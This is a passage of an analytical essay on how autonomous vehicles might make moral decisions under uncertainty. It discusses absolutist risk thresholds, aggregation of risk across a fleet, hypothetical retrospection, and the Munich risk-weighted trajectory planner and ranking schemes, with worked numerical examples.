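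Parfit illustrated the difference with a case he adapted from Donald Regan. Floodwater is rising around a hundred miners, who are all in one of two shafts. The rescuers think each shaft is equally likely and have time to close only one of three floodgates.

| Gate closed | Saved if the miners are in shaft A | Saved if they are in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Gate 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Gate 3 | 90 | 90 |

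Almost everyone thinks the rescuers should close gate 3, which saves 90 people for certain, while gates 1 and 2 each save 50 on average. Yet the rescuers know that gate 3 is the wrong choice given all the facts, because one of the other gates would save all hundred. Gate 1 has a 50% chance of being the right choice in that sense, and gate 3 has none. It is therefore a mistake to program a machine to pick whichever action is most likely to be right given all the facts. Braking gently for a shape that might be a person is like closing gate 3, because braking hard would be better if somebody is there and driving on would be better if nobody is.

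Only the evidence-relative sense can guide a machine while it is acting, because a program can't take as input a fact that its sensors have not supplied. Some philosophers think this is the sense that matters for people too. On Michael Zimmerman's "prospective view", which Holly Smith discusses in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, what someone is obliged to do depends on the evidence available to them. (Parfit also had a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the agent actually believes. In a badly calibrated car the evidence might support a 20% chance of a person while the software calculates 2%, and the car could then do what its own figures recommend and still act wrongly given the evidence.)

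### Forbidding every risk, or only certain killing

The strictest way to apply "never kill an innocent person" to probabilities is to forbid any act that has a chance above zero of killing one. Driving at walking pace has such a chance, as do braking, since the car behind may crash, and pulling over, since a cyclist may be passing. Even a parked car might roll away. If every option breaks the rule, the rule gives no reason to choose one over another. Huemer makes the same point about promises, since almost anything a person does today might break a promise they made years ago and have forgotten.

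An absolutist could instead apply the rule only when the chance of killing an innocent person is exactly 100%, but then the rule would hardly ever apply. A typical classifier can't assign "pedestrian" a probability of exactly 100%, because it always leaves some small probability for the other labels.

A more promising rescue limits the prohibition to intentional killing, as the doctrine of double effect does. A car company may not know whether its cars will kill anyone, but it can be fairly sure that it doesn't intend them to. Huemer replies that this leaves out the case where someone does intend to harm a particular person, believes that the person is an attacker, and might be mistaken. How sure must they be? The answer can again be "completely", "not at all" or something in between. For cars, then, the doctrine removes much of the difficulty, because nearly all the deaths they cause are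 side effects. But an autonomous weapon selects people in order to attack them. (The law of war adds a presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.)

### A cut-off and the two skiers

That leaves a limit somewhere between zero and 100%. Good enough consequences can justify a risk below the limit, but nothing can justify one above it. Unlike an action threshold calculated from consequences, this limit doesn't move when the consequences change.

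Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised the standard objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, with an example that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and a marksman can prevent each avalanche only by shooting the skier. The marksman believes that it is right to shoot a murderer but always wrong to shoot someone who is causing the danger innocently. He isn't sure whether each skier is a murderer or innocent.

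Suppose the limit is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The marksman may shoot either skier, since 4% is below the limit. The chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784, or 7.84%

So he may shoot the first and may shoot the second, but may not shoot both. This seems absurd, and more so if he can hit both with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 7.84% risk, so the rule would forbid it while allowing two separate shots with the same result.

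Under the principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it is right to do both. The principle does not cover acts that are right only if you don't do the other. For example, a bomb disposal officer may be able to make a bomb safe by cutting the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. The two skiers are not connected in this way, because shooting one does not affect whether the other is innocent.

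It is also unclear why the limit should be 5% and not 4% or 6%, an objection Jackson and Smith raised again in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016). Tarsney's answer doesn't require assigning numerical values to the outcomes. He imagines someone with tickets to a big game who can't remember whether he promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. From best to worst, the possible results are keeping a promise, enjoying the game with no promise broken, painting when he never promised to, and breaking a promise. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, then for every result on that list, painting is at least as likely as the game to bring something as good or better, and for some results it is more likely. Economists call this *stochastic dominance*, and picking the dominated option seems hard to justify. Below 50%, the game is more likely to bring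 one of the top two results, so painting no longer dominates.

This explains why there is a sharp limit, but 50% is far too high for a car, because it would permit driving at a shape with a 49% chance of being a person. Tarsney concedes that the limit also looks too lax for a judge sentencing someone who may be innocent. He presents it as a minimum requirement that stricter principles may add to, and he shows that the limit drops if the agent is also unsure about the benefits. In his example, it drops to 40% if the team has a one-in-three chance of losing and spoiling the afternoon.

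### Adding up small risks across a fleet

The skiers may look like a philosopher's curiosity, but a fleet of cars repeats the problem on a large scale. Suppose that every time a car decides not to brake for a doubtful detection, it runs a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone. Ten thousand cars that each make a hundred such decisions a day will make a million in one day. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is

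1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The last column of the table shows how small the risk of each decision would have to be to keep the total at 5%.

| Decisions | Chance of at least one death at one in a million each | Risk allowed per decision for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 19,500 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 1.95 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 19.5 million |
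| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 1 in 195 million |

A limit on the total risk therefore becomes stricter with every car sold and every day driven, although no single decision has become more dangerous. Huemer's version concerns criminal trials. Even if a country convicted people only when the chance of their innocence was a thousandth of the permitted limit, after millions of trials it would almost certainly have punished somebody innocent. A limit on the total risk would therefore forbid nearly any system of criminal justice for a large society.

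It also matters whose risks go into the total. If everyone's risks count toward one total, a careful car may have to stop because another company's cars drove badly yesterday. If each agent has a separate total, a new car may take risks that are forbidden to an identical car that has driven 200,000 kilometres. Huemer finds the same oddity in juries, where the required standard of proof would depend on how many trials the jurors had already served on.

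Tarsney's own solution is to judge each choice separately, without adding up the risks across choices. He tests it with a series of cases, starting with one person who may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Presumably a thousand people may each do the same, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is then about 99.996%. One person may presumably also do it a thousand times in her life, or a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons or a master button that works them all. If the separate buttons are removed and only the master button remains, she faces a single choice that is almost certain to kill an innocent person. Tarsney thinks this is the least implausible place for an absolutist to refuse. An absolutist who accepts this choice too will find it hard to reject the last cases, in which exactly ten innocent people are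 certain to die and she knows their names, and accepting those means giving up absolutism.

A fleet designer has something very like the master button, because she writes one program with one threshold for every car and can't decide later about each street and each pedestrian. If this counts as a single choice, it carries a 63% chance of a death, which exceeds any plausible limit, while a million human drivers who each ran a one-in-a-million risk would all stay within it. She could make several choices by setting different thresholds for different conditions, but each would still cover a great many cars. Tarsney admits that he has no worked-out account of where one choice ends and the next begins, and that this may be fatal to his proposal.

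### What each person can object to

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith by defending the cut-off, as long as the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to being shot if the chance that he is innocent is too high, but at 4% neither can. The combined 7.84% is the chance that at least one of them is innocent. No individual faces that risk, so nobody can object to it, and the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two.

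A limit based on what each person can object to would have to cover a lifetime of encounters with cars. If a million different pedestrians each face a one-in-a-million risk, none of them has much of a complaint, even though one of them will probably die. But people who live in cities meet cars repeatedly. Someone who has 20 such encounters a day for 50 years, at one in a million each, has about a 31% chance of being killed. Huemer points out that one person may be exposed twice, and grants that this may trouble the defenders less because such cases are rarer, but in traffic they are normal. A car also has no information about how many risks the person in front of it has already faced, or from whom.

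Huemer's stronger objection is about numbers. He sets the limit at 10% and imagines a soldier in a just war with three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it cost:

- shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant;
- bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are all innocent with a probability of 10% and otherwise all combatants;
- let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

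If only the risk to each individual counts, shooting the one man is forbidden but destroying one of the ten cities is not, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying.

If knowingly killing innocent people is forbidden whatever each person's risk, the prohibition covers both the soldier, who knows the missile will kill innocent people, and the maker of a large fleet of cars, who is 99.995% certain that the fleet will. To forbid the missile and allow the fleet, a defender of the prohibition has to appeal to intention. The soldier uses the deaths as a means of ending the war, while the carmaker foresees deaths that it would rather avoid. I find no better place to draw the line, but it leaves open how many foreseen deaths are too many.

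 Answering that means weighing deaths against benefits, which absolutists hoped to avoid.

Huemer gives up absolute prohibitions. If knowingly killing an innocent person counts against an act with some large but finite weight W, then a probability p of doing so counts against it with weight p × W. Two acts that each carry a 4% risk then count twice as much as one, and there is no special threshold at 5%. This also means that small goods can outweigh small risks of killing. If a death weighs as much as ten million hours of lost time, a one-in-a-million risk of death weighs as much as ten hours. Huemer's claim that rights would still be overridden only in extreme circumstances applies when the killing is certain. With risks as small as those in traffic, rights would be overridden every day. Somebody would also still have to choose W.

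Absolutists have also tried to build a scale of value on which benefits can justify small risks but never large ones. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this notoriously difficult, because if some benefit outweighs a small risk, a bigger benefit should outweigh a bigger risk.

### Whether to settle the ideal case first

All these proposals start with a rule for known facts and then adapt it to probabilities. That order is disputed. Keeling defends it, and would settle the value of known outcomes before putting them into his expected-value formula. His best argument is that a risk is a risk of some outcome, so nobody can say how bad a 2% chance of a collision is without knowing how bad the collision would be. He also defines outcomes broadly enough to include how they came about, so a death the car caused can count as worse than one it failed to prevent.

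Nyholm and Smids disagree, as does Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk whose work they draw on. All three hold that uncertainty changes the moral character of a situation, so it needs moral evaluation of its own. Lundgren, who sides with them, calls this the *uncertainty approach*.

Suppose one version of a car's software will kill exactly one of 1,000 pedestrians, each equally likely to be the victim, while another version will certainly kill one particular pedestrian. One person dies either way, so a calculation that counts deaths rates the two versions equal, but most people would think the second much worse. Keeling can reply that dying after a fair chance is a different outcome from dying without one, and give the two outcomes different values. The formula then gives the right answer. But a trolley case in which everybody's fate is known involves no chances, so the designer can't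 get those values from it. She has to make a moral judgement about risk before she can fill in the formula.

Lundgren also objects to what he calls the "science-fiction presumption". The philosopher Derek Leben, for instance, supposes that a car can estimate each person's likelihood of survival in each outcome. A principle designed for such a car may not help one that cannot make these estimates.

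Lundgren mentions a compromise in a footnote, which is to settle the ideal cases first and then treat the ethics of uncertainty as a separate moral question. That seems to keep what is right in Keeling's argument without leaving questions of fairness to decision theory. (Keeling may have moved too. Lundgren notes that his later doctoral thesis seems to take a different view.)

### Judging a choice by looking back on it

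Hansson has proposed a procedure called *hypothetical retrospection*. Before choosing, the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice would still be defensible given what was known at the time. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains it with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a free holiday in Hawaii. Somebody who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing but can still say that an even chance of Hawaii was worth more than an apple, while somebody who takes the apple has to admit to passing up that chance. The coin toss is therefore the better choice.

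Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people often feel regret about things they could not have known. Kolker and colleagues therefore use the term *negative retrospection*, which means that the reasoning behind the choice was faulty. The comparison is always between options, since choosing A means choosing it instead of B. This helps to avoid forbidding every risk, because an act that might kill somebody can be defensible if every alternative was worse. It also avoids having to set a rate of exchange between unlike goods, such as apples and holidays.

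### The lost insulin, step by step

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, turned the procedure into an algorithm for plans with several steps. Their example is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. A new supply will arrive in two hours. Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If he steals the insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die.

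The designers first choose the moral theories, which here are a utilitarian theory that counts each death as −10 and an absolute rule that any chance of stealing is wrong. The algorithm then evaluates each plan under each theory.

| Plan | Chance that Hal dies | Chance that Carla dies | Expected utility | Involves stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait both hours | 84% | 0% | −8.4 | No |
| Steal at once | 25% | 25% | −5 | Yes |
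| Wait an hour, then steal | 70% | 10% | −8 | Yes |

Next it drops every plan that another plan beats on one theory and at least equals on the rest. Stealing at once has a higher expected utility than waiting an hour and then stealing, and is no worse under the rule against stealing, so this step removes the delayed theft and leaves two plans.

The algorithm now lists every way each plan could turn out, which Kolker and colleagues call its histories. For each history, it writes an argument, looking back from the end, that it was right to follow the plan, which led to this history with this probability. An argument for one plan attacks an argument for the other if, on some moral theory, its history turned out better and its plan was also expected to do better. The second condition keeps the person who lost the coin toss from being faulted only for bad luck.

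| Plan and history | Probability | Utilitarian attack | Attack from the rule against stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, Hal lives | 0.16 | No | No |
| Wait, Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| Wait, Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| Steal, both live | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Steal, only Hal dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Steal, only Carla dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Steal, both die | 0.10 | No | Yes |

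A utilitarian cannot fault Hal for stealing, even if both people die, because stealing had the better odds. But if he steals, he breaks the rule against stealing, however things turn out.

Finally, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of the histories under attack, separately for each theory. The sum is the plan's *non-acceptability*, and the algorithm chooses the plan with the lowest value. Waiting scores 0.84 and stealing scores 1, so if the two theories rank equally, Hal should stay at home and accept an 84% chance of dying.

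That troubling answer comes from the scoring. Non-acceptability measures how likely a plan is to violate a theory but not how serious the violation is, so a certain theft counts for more than a probable death. Designers can avoid this by ranking the theories, but then their ranking settles the dilemma. If utilitarianism comes first, it blocks the attacks from the rule against stealing and stealing scores zero, while waiting scores zero if the rule comes first.

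(Kolker and colleagues also give a formula that counts each attacking argument, and describe it as equivalent. It isn't quite. All three histories of waiting attack each history of stealing, so stealing would score 3, and the score would change if somebody divided one history into two.)

The experiment used a longer version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal may be caught on the way and may leave Carla money. It also replaced the single utilitarian theory with one for Hal's welfare and one for Carla's. With these ranked equally, the algorithm chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the rule against stealing raised the figure to 0.237 but did not change the choice. Letting Hal pay reduced it to 0.147. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to stay at home. Each run took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop.

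The algorithm recommended stealing here partly because Hal is in much greater danger. He now has a 60% chance of dying every ten minutes, so his chance of surviving all 200 minutes without insulin is about one in 90 million. Another reason is that the rule against stealing adds only 0.128 to the score, which matches the chance that he avoids arrest and survives two steps (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4). The rule counts less against Hal's plan the more likely he is to die on the way to the insulin.

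Kolker and colleagues' absolute rule treats any chance of a violation as a violation, so it wouldn't help a car choose between plans. Every plan for driving has some chance of killing an innocent person, so "never kill an innocent person" would rate all plans the same and produce no attacks. Their 2023 version works better because it compares how likely each action was to break the rule. A car could then prefer a plan with a 1% chance of killing someone to one with a 5% chance. The newer framework could include such a rule, although they didn't test one.

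The algorithm also evaluates choices in retrospect only from the end of each history, while Hansson would consider moments along the way. Its defence of a choice also depends on accurate probabilities. If a car hit somebody after calculating a 0.01% risk, its choice could be defensible in retrospect, but not if the true risk was 5% and its perception system was badly calibrated.

For a car, the method's largest gap is its assumption that the machine knows the present state and is uncertain only about what will happen next. It uses an ordinary Markov decision process, in which Hal knows that he has no insulin and that Carla has some. A car approaching a dark shape on a wet street cannot tell whether the shape is a person. Designers could add the unknown fact as another branch, with some histories starting from a person in the lane and others from a bin bag. The plan would have to be the same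 for both until a sensor reading separated them, and every possible reading would split the histories again. A car may receive ten readings in a second, and if each has two possible results, they could multiply the number of histories by 1,024. Kolker and colleagues already expect computing time to grow exponentially, and recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

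## Motion planners that weigh and share out risk

Hal had three plans to choose from, but a car in traffic has many possible paths and has to choose again several times a second. Motion planners usually give each path a penalty score and take the path with the lowest. Some researchers have added penalties for the risk that each path imposes on each person nearby, so that the car shares out risk according to a published formula. The weights in the formula are moral judgements by its designers.

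### From candidate paths to a choice

A widely discussed planner of this kind comes from the Technical University of Munich. It combines five principles: low total risk, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp presented it in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), having posted the formulas in a 2022 preprint with the same title.

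The planner generates many candidate trajectories, each of which specifies where the car will be at every moment of the planning period. For each trajectory, it calculates a risk for every detected road user. It then sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, on course to hit something, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It scores every trajectory in the best level that isn't empty and picks the one with the best score. The car follows that trajectory for one time step, and then the planner starts again.

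The maximum acceptable risk is a softer version of the absolutist's cut-off. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the car may still take one, so the rule never leaves it without an action. The planner then ignores travel time and comfort and compares only the risks. Geisslinger and colleagues think society should choose the limit, and they don't propose a value.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread around it. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B:

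Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the relative speed of the two, and the lighter one's speed changes more. For example, a cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg and are moving at 18 km/h. If a 1,500 kg car hits them from behind at 50 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by 8.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.5.

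The second formula turns Δv into a probability of serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and sex, which German rules exclude anyway. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The planner takes the highest value of probability times harm along the trajectory as each person's risk, R, rather than adding up the values, because collision probabilities at successive moments aren't independent.

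Four terms then combine the risks of n road users:

- Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n
- Equality: J_E = the average difference in risk between any two road users
- Worst case: J_M = (the largest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, where each r is at least 0 and below 1

The cost of the risks is

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

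and for valid trajectories the planner adds costs for lost time and discomfort. The worst-case term borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. It ignores how likely the harm is, and the exponent γ keeps it from swamping the other terms.

The responsibility term makes a person's risk count for less if they created the danger. The planner calculates the area that a road user could legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the road user would have to break a rule to be there, so their responsibility, r, goes up. Drivers also get a small r for the mass and speed they bring into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the calculation can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

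They say the shared weight w_B ensures that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without benefit. The formulas in the preprint don't guarantee this, because J_B is divided by n and J_R is not. With three road users and an r of 0.5, the two terms together fall as that person's risk rises. Dividing J_R by n would fix this, and is probably what they intended.

### Passing a cyclist or staying behind

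Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the maximum acceptable risk with a car that stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit. The numbers below are invented to show how the whole calculation works.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h behind a cyclist at 18 km/h, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. If the car overtakes, the chance of hitting the cyclist is 2%, with a harm of 0.4, so the cyclist's risk is 0.008. The chance of hitting the oncoming car is 0.5%, with a harm of 0.3 to the people in each car, so their risk is 0.0015 each. If the car slows down and stays behind, the chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.1%, with a harm of 0.2, so the cyclist's risk is 0.0002 and nobody else faces any. Both trajectories stay within the maximum acceptable risk of 0.01. All the weights are 1, nobody is at fault and γ is 5. The table gives the costs in thousandths.

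| Cost | Overtake | Stay behind | Overtake, cyclist missed | Slow down, cyclist missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Equality | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 10.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Lost time | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Discomfort | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sum | 19.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

Staying behind scores much better than overtaking when the car detects the cyclist. If the car doesn't detect the cyclist, the planner leaves the largest risk out of its sum and rates overtaking above slowing down.

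In practice, the result would be worse than a risky overtaking manoeuvre, because a planner with no cyclist in its list would not pull out at all. It had ruled out driving straight on at 50 km/h because the car would hit the cyclist. Now it assigns that path zero risk, so the car takes it whatever moral weights are chosen.

False detections of people, even on the pavement, can also distort the result. If the planner detected seven pedestrians who were in no danger, the first two costs of overtaking would fall from 8.0 to 3.1 in total, because both are averages over everyone detected. This would happen whether or not the pedestrians were real, and the cyclist would be in as much danger as before.

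### Weighting a risk by the chance that somebody is there

Geisslinger and colleagues state that uncertainty in driving runs from detecting and locating road users to controlling the vehicle, and that their planner covers only the prediction of other people's movements. One way to extend it is to multiply each risk by the probability that the object exists:

R = P(exists) × P(collision if it exists) × H

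Suppose the detector gives the cyclist a 30% chance of being real. A planner that discards everything below 50% would drive straight on. With the extra factor, driving straight on has a risk of 0.3 × 1 × 0.4, or 0.12, which is 12 times the limit of 0.01. That limit now works as an action threshold, ruling out driving straight on whenever the probability of a cyclist is above 2.5%.

The worst-case term is harder to adapt because it ignores probability on purpose. At a 1% chance of a cyclist, driving straight on would be within the risk limit, but it would cost 14.2 thousandths, against 6.3 for slowing down. Most of that 14.2 comes from the worst case, so the car would slow to cycling speed for something that is almost certainly not there. If the designer also multiplies the worst case by 1%, driving straight on costs 4.1 and the car carries on. The term then no longer protects the worst-off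 regardless of probability, which was the reason for including it. (The designer would also have to relax the rule against trajectories that are planned to hit something, or every faint false alarm would block the lane.)

*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) describes a planner that does use existence probabilities, although it has no ethical terms. It plans a tree of trajectories, with branches for the different states the world may turn out to be in. Two obstacles that may or may not exist give four possible states. The planner was compared with one that treats every reported obstacle as real. With costs measured relative to a planner with perfect information, the tree reduced them by 65% when 90% of the obstacles were false alarms, and by 74% when 75% were. Planning took longer in the second case because the car met more real obstacles. The costs measure how well the car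 drove, so they don't show how the method would share out risk between people.

Existence probabilities help with doubtful detections, but when a detector reports nothing, the planner has no probability to multiply by. It could calculate one with Bayes' rule if it had the rate at which the detector misses people in the current conditions. *SAFARI* (2026), which presents an inspection robot that looks for litter and other objects, notes that the robot's detector gives no such rate, so a non-detection can't be converted directly into evidence that nothing is there. The robot instead weights non-detections by distance and by the size of object it is looking for. With a setting suited to larger objects, it found the rubbish bins but missed some of the smaller litter.

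Memory partly compensates for missed detections, because the software can keep track of an object for a while after the detector loses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine missed detections in a row. In its example, with a stopped car ahead, five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in 10% of frames and the misses were independent, the probability of nine in a row would be one in a billion, but errors in successive frames are often related.

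Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway simulations in which the car stopped detecting the vehicle ahead. When the gap lasted more than 0.4 seconds, the car braked 0.6 seconds late on average and crashed in 27.3% of runs. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object, much as Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

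### When the collision probability is wrong

A planner can also miscalculate the risks even when it detects everyone. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) reviews planners that limit the probability of a collision, and reports that their predicted collision rates differ systematically from the observed ones. The predicted rates are often much too high, which makes the car too cautious. If the planner overestimates every risk, the car may stop moving altogether, which engineers call the *freezing robot problem*.

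A more worrying problem is *probability dilution*, in which greater uncertainty makes an action look safer. Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian if she is within a metre of the centre of its path, and its best estimate puts her exactly in the centre. If the standard deviation of that estimate is half a metre, the collision probability is 95%. If fog raises the standard deviation to five metres, the probability drops to 16%, even though the pedestrian is in the same place, because the prediction now spreads over a much wider area. A rule that permits any trajectory below a certain risk therefore becomes more permissive as the sensors get worse, unless the designer lowers the risk limit or the car's speed in poor visibility.

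In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with the Munich planner's prediction network when they used it for a newer planner. The network often made overconfident, physically impossible predictions, especially for the first moments. They replaced those predictions with a simple model in which vehicles keep their speed and rate of turn.

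### Tests in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists faced clearly lower risk with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. The university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), which funded the work, drew the same conclusion about cyclists.

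The accidents in the simulation gave weaker support, because there were few of them and the total harm to other road users was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues switched the responsibility term off. They gave the other principles equal weights as an example, without arguing that those weights are right.

Equal weights can make the planner choose a trajectory that is more dangerous for everyone. Suppose one trajectory gives each of two road users a risk of 0.010, and another gives them risks of 0.002 and 0.008. The second is safer for both, but its total-risk cost of 0.005 and equality cost of 0.006 add up to 0.011. The first has a total-risk cost of 0.010 and no equality cost, so the planner picks it if the worst harm is the same in both cases. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is a standard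 objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner's use of ethical principles. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argued that it takes some of the principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner may predict exactly where both vehicles will be, but the other driver doesn't know. Their own planner therefore also estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move. They simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, with three versions of the planner, which minimised the car's own risk, minimised everyone else's, or balanced the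 two. Compared with the first version, the balanced one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%.

The percentages that make this trade-off look favorable are the planner's own risk estimates, not injury figures. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. They report no computing times, and their planner considers only road users that the car has sensed.

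The Munich formulas can also be used to train a driving network. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a neural network called EthicAR by trial and error on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios. It was rewarded for progress and had to keep a risk score, which combined total risk, equality and worst case, below a limit. On 75 new scenarios, with the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a network trained without any risk score. In one scenario, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a congested oncoming lane, while the network trained without a risk score tried to squeeze past.

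Li and Okhrin also report that considering others made EthicAR safer for its own passengers, but this was true only at the two stricter limits. At the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk for its own car (0.025 against 0.031).

EthicAR receives the positions of only the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians and cyclists, so its input omits the fifth-nearest pedestrian or cyclist even if the sensors detect everyone. Li and Okhrin assume a reliable perception module that supplies accurate data in real time. Their results therefore show what the Munich cost terms can do with good data, but not what happens when a cyclist is missing from the data.

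### Ranking people's claims

The Munich planner gives everyone's risk the same weight, except for people responsible for the danger. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes ranking people in unavoidable collisions, an approach it calls *Ethical Valence Theory*. Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the worse their injuries would be. Each also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how important the public thinks it is to protect that kind of person. A *moral profile* then determines how the car balances its passengers' safety against everyone else's.

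Evans and colleagues give an example ranking that puts young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. A group's rank depends on its highest-ranked members. They also describe two profiles. *Risk-averse altruism* protects the highest-ranked road user as long as the car's passengers don't face severe harm. *Threshold egoism* protects the passengers as long as nobody who ranks above them faces severe harm. For a pedestrian, harm counts as severe if the crash changes their speed by more than 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h).

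In one worked example, the car must hit a young pedestrian, another vehicle or a wall. The car carries one young passenger and two adults, and the other vehicle carries a young passenger and an old one.

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, the altruistic car runs over the young pedestrian, because every option could severely injure its passengers and in that case it minimises harm to them. The egoistic car hits the wall, because the pedestrian and the people in the other vehicle all rank above its passengers. At the lower speed, hitting the wall or the pedestrian no longer counts as severe for the passengers, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car runs over the pedestrian.

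These decisions depend on labels that a car can easily get wrong. If the pedestrian is 17 and the classifier takes her for an adult, she drops from first place to below the car's young passenger. At 54 km/h, the egoistic car would then no longer have to protect her, and under its rule it would hit her instead of the wall. A small error in speed or mass changes the result of the Munich formula only slightly, whereas an error of one year in a ranking by age group can change whom the car hits.

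A false alarm could be equally serious. If the pedestrian is actually a reflection, the egoistic car drives its passengers into a wall without saving anyone. Evans and colleagues model uncertainty about where the car ends up, giving a manoeuvre an 80% chance of going as planned and each neighbouring outcome a 10% chance. But they assume that the car observes everyone's position perfectly, and they describe age, sex and height as features that its classifiers can detect. They acknowledge that German rules would forbid the use of most such features, leaving little more than categories like "cyclist" and "pedestrian". Ranking people by type of road user would require less information and be less prone to error, but it would still depend on the car labelling them correctly.

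The first version of the theory applied only when every action would break one of the car's duties, such as keeping people from harm. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues extended it to ordinary driving, where a person's valence weights the penalty for approaching them. The car slows down earlier or leaves more room for someone with a stronger claim. This is a better use of uncertain labels because a mistake usually means the car passes someone too closely, not that it kills them. But mistakes then affect people every day instead of only in rare emergencies.

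### Networks without a list of road users

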